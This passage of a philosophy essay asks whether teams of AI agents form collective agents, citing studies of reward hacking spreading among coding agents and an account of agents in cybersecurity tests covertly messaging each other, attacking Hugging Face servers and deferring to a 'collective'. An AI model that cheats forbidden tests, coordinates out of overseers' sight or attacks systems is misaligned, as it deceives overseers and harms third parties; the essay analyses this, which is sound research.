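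Watkins's argument applies poorly to AI agents, because they vary in ways that our experience of people doesn't prepare us for. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Seeing that the system had accepted one cheat by a teammate raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent in one OpenAI model and from 17 to 58 percent in another, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Nobody could have predicted these differences from a general familiarity with how agents behave.

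A better reason to study the individual agents may be that researchers can run the same model hundreds of times and change one line of its input, which they can't do with a shareholder or a voter. This supports looking for individual-level mechanisms where they are easy to test, but it doesn't show that explanations must stay at the individual level.

In AI systems, it is also less clear what counts as an individual agent. Many AI agents combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic aims at accurate predictions, and the actor aims at whatever the critic rates highly. If the rewards change so that a different action brings the most, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to it. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they behave as if they did. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*,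 Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that treating the pair as a single reward-seeking agent gives the right predictions. An individualist who counts the whole AI agent as the individual has therefore already accepted an agent made of parts with different aims.

### When a group is predictable as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues generalize this into a test. A group counts as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They compare a detailed model that includes every member with a simpler one that treats the group as a single agent. When we change something in the detailed model, such as what a member wants, and translate that change into the terms of the simple model, the simple model has to give the right answer.

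The test would be too easy to pass without a further condition, because we can describe anything as an agent that doesn't care what happens. For example, we can describe a rock as choosing to lie still and being equally satisfied with every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if it would adopt a different policy in some other circumstances.

They also prove a result that rules out some higher-level agents. Suppose that each part of a group would keep the same policy whatever happened elsewhere, and that the simple model keeps all the information on which the group's actions depend. Then the group isn't a non-trivial agent in the simple model. For example, the thermostats in a building might each turn on the heating below 20 degrees. They react to the temperature, but they would all keep the same rule even if heating started to make the rooms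 colder. Describing them together as "the building" doesn't produce an agent that wants the rooms warm. The result doesn't cover groups whose parts adapt to each other, as most AI agents in a team presumably would.

Sharing a goal isn't enough either. Suppose two agents both want the payoff in this table to be as high as possible.

| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
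| **First agent chooses A** | 1 | 0 |
| **First agent chooses B** | 0 | 2 |

If both agents choose A, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would always choose B twice. Treating the pair as one agent therefore gives a wrong prediction, even though the two want exactly the same thing. The prediction is right if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Whether identical copies of an AI system with identical goals form a collective agent might therefore depend on how they reason about each other.

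Jørgensen and colleagues then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen gains something from the country's own pollution, q, and loses something from the total pollution of all five countries, Q. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The citizens of each country vote on q. In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form but its own three numbers. The researchers made citizens care less about polluting, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict how much each country would pollute. For comparison, they used a prediction that pollution would stay where it was before the change.

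| How a country decides | Error when countries are agents | Error when predicting no change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It maximizes its citizens' total utility, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| A citizen drawn at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result is the least surprising because the sum of citizens' utilities of this form has the same form, so under this rule a country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model describes. The small remaining error arises because a neural network had to learn how changes in the citizens affect the country. Median voting is a better test because a country need not behave like a single agent under that rule, yet it very nearly does. Under random dictatorship, a country's behavior depends on who is drawn, as a divided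 court's decision depends on its ninth judge.

A strict individualist can accept all these numbers and still deny that the simulation contains five national agents in addition to its 1,000 citizens. The researchers computed the correct answers from the citizens' choices, so a model of the citizens would have made no error. Predicting no change is also a weak baseline, and beating it doesn't show that we need country-level agents. The network that computed each country's preferences took the change in every citizen's preferences as input, so the successful predictions still relied on individual-level information.

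The individualist can also deny that being predictable as an agent is the same as being one. List agrees on this point, because he treats such predictability only as evidence that something meets his three conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that their test captures everything philosophers mean by agency. But the individualist still has to explain why the simple model works so well under two voting rules and fails under the third. Saying that the citizens did it doesn't explain this, because that is true under all three rules. The difference comes from how the voting rule combines the citizens' preferences, and many different sets of citizens would give the same result.

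### Collective patterns without a group agent

Cheating can spread through a group of AI agents without the group wanting anything. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the earlier code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were honest. In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

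Nothing in these networks resembled a group agent. They had no procedure for forming a common view, and each agent responded to the few others it could see. When the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule, which would be strange if the networks had acquired a goal of cheating. The explanation is similar to Hayek's account of how a footpath forms, in which each walker makes the same route easier for the next.

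Vaid's other experiments are a problem for an individualist who wants to study each agent alone. Only 7 percent of agents running the model used in the networks cheated when they worked alone. But when Vaid added one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had neither that sentence nor earlier work to look at. An explanation of the cheating therefore has to mention what agents could see of one another, or the rule for accepting work. Such a rule is a social fact if anything in a team of AI agents is, so explanatory holism may be right about these teams even if none of them is a group agent.

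Group performance doesn't require a group agent either. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, split 16 clues to a puzzle among several AI agents. Accuracy was 26 percent when three agents received two clues each, 96 percent when they received four each, and 100 percent when four agents received four different clues each. When all the clues were covered and each agent's report was checked, a team using a small model beat a much larger model by 58 percentage points with the same number of calls. Han concludes that the teams' failures are "not reducible to weakness inside any one agent". That is right, but an individualist who allows relations between agents can agree. The experimenter decided who received which clue, and the results can be explained without attributing a goal to the team.

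Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose comparing a team's performance with the best one agent could do with the same resources. If the team scores 90 and the single agent 60, the team's collaboration gain is 1.5. A gain above 1 shows that working together helped, but it doesn't show that the team is an agent. A badly organized company may have goals of its own even if it achieves less than one competent person would.

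The hardest case so far arose by accident in 2026, when OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents that were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave each other messages. According to a study by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 later took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum 2026) describes how the agents developed ways to claim shared resources, delegate work and tell each other to stop. Projects continued as their coordinators came and went. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" when asked to risk its own run to get information for the others.

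Grinbaum calls the result "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The collective outlasted its members and influenced what they did, but it had no stable membership and no unified way of reaching decisions. Under List and Pettit's conditions, the missing decision procedure matters most, because without one it is hard to say what the collective itself believed or wanted. The agent's remark doesn't settle whether the collective was an agent, since an AI agent could obey a collective that has no will of its own, just as Weber thought that officials act on an idea of the state although the state is not an agent.

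Grinbaum also says that an explanation of one agent's behaviour is always incomplete if it looks only at that agent's original task, because we need to know what other agents had promised, assigned and agreed. But Grinbaum doesn't claim that the collective is irreducible to its members. Investigators have unusually detailed evidence for an individual-level account because the messages survive, though there were so many that they had to use AI systems to help read them. Microfoundations are therefore easier to provide here than for the French Revolution. If a later collective of this kind adopted a fixed way of settling disagreements and kept to the results as its members changed, its messages would show how it did so and would be the best evidence that it had become a group agent.
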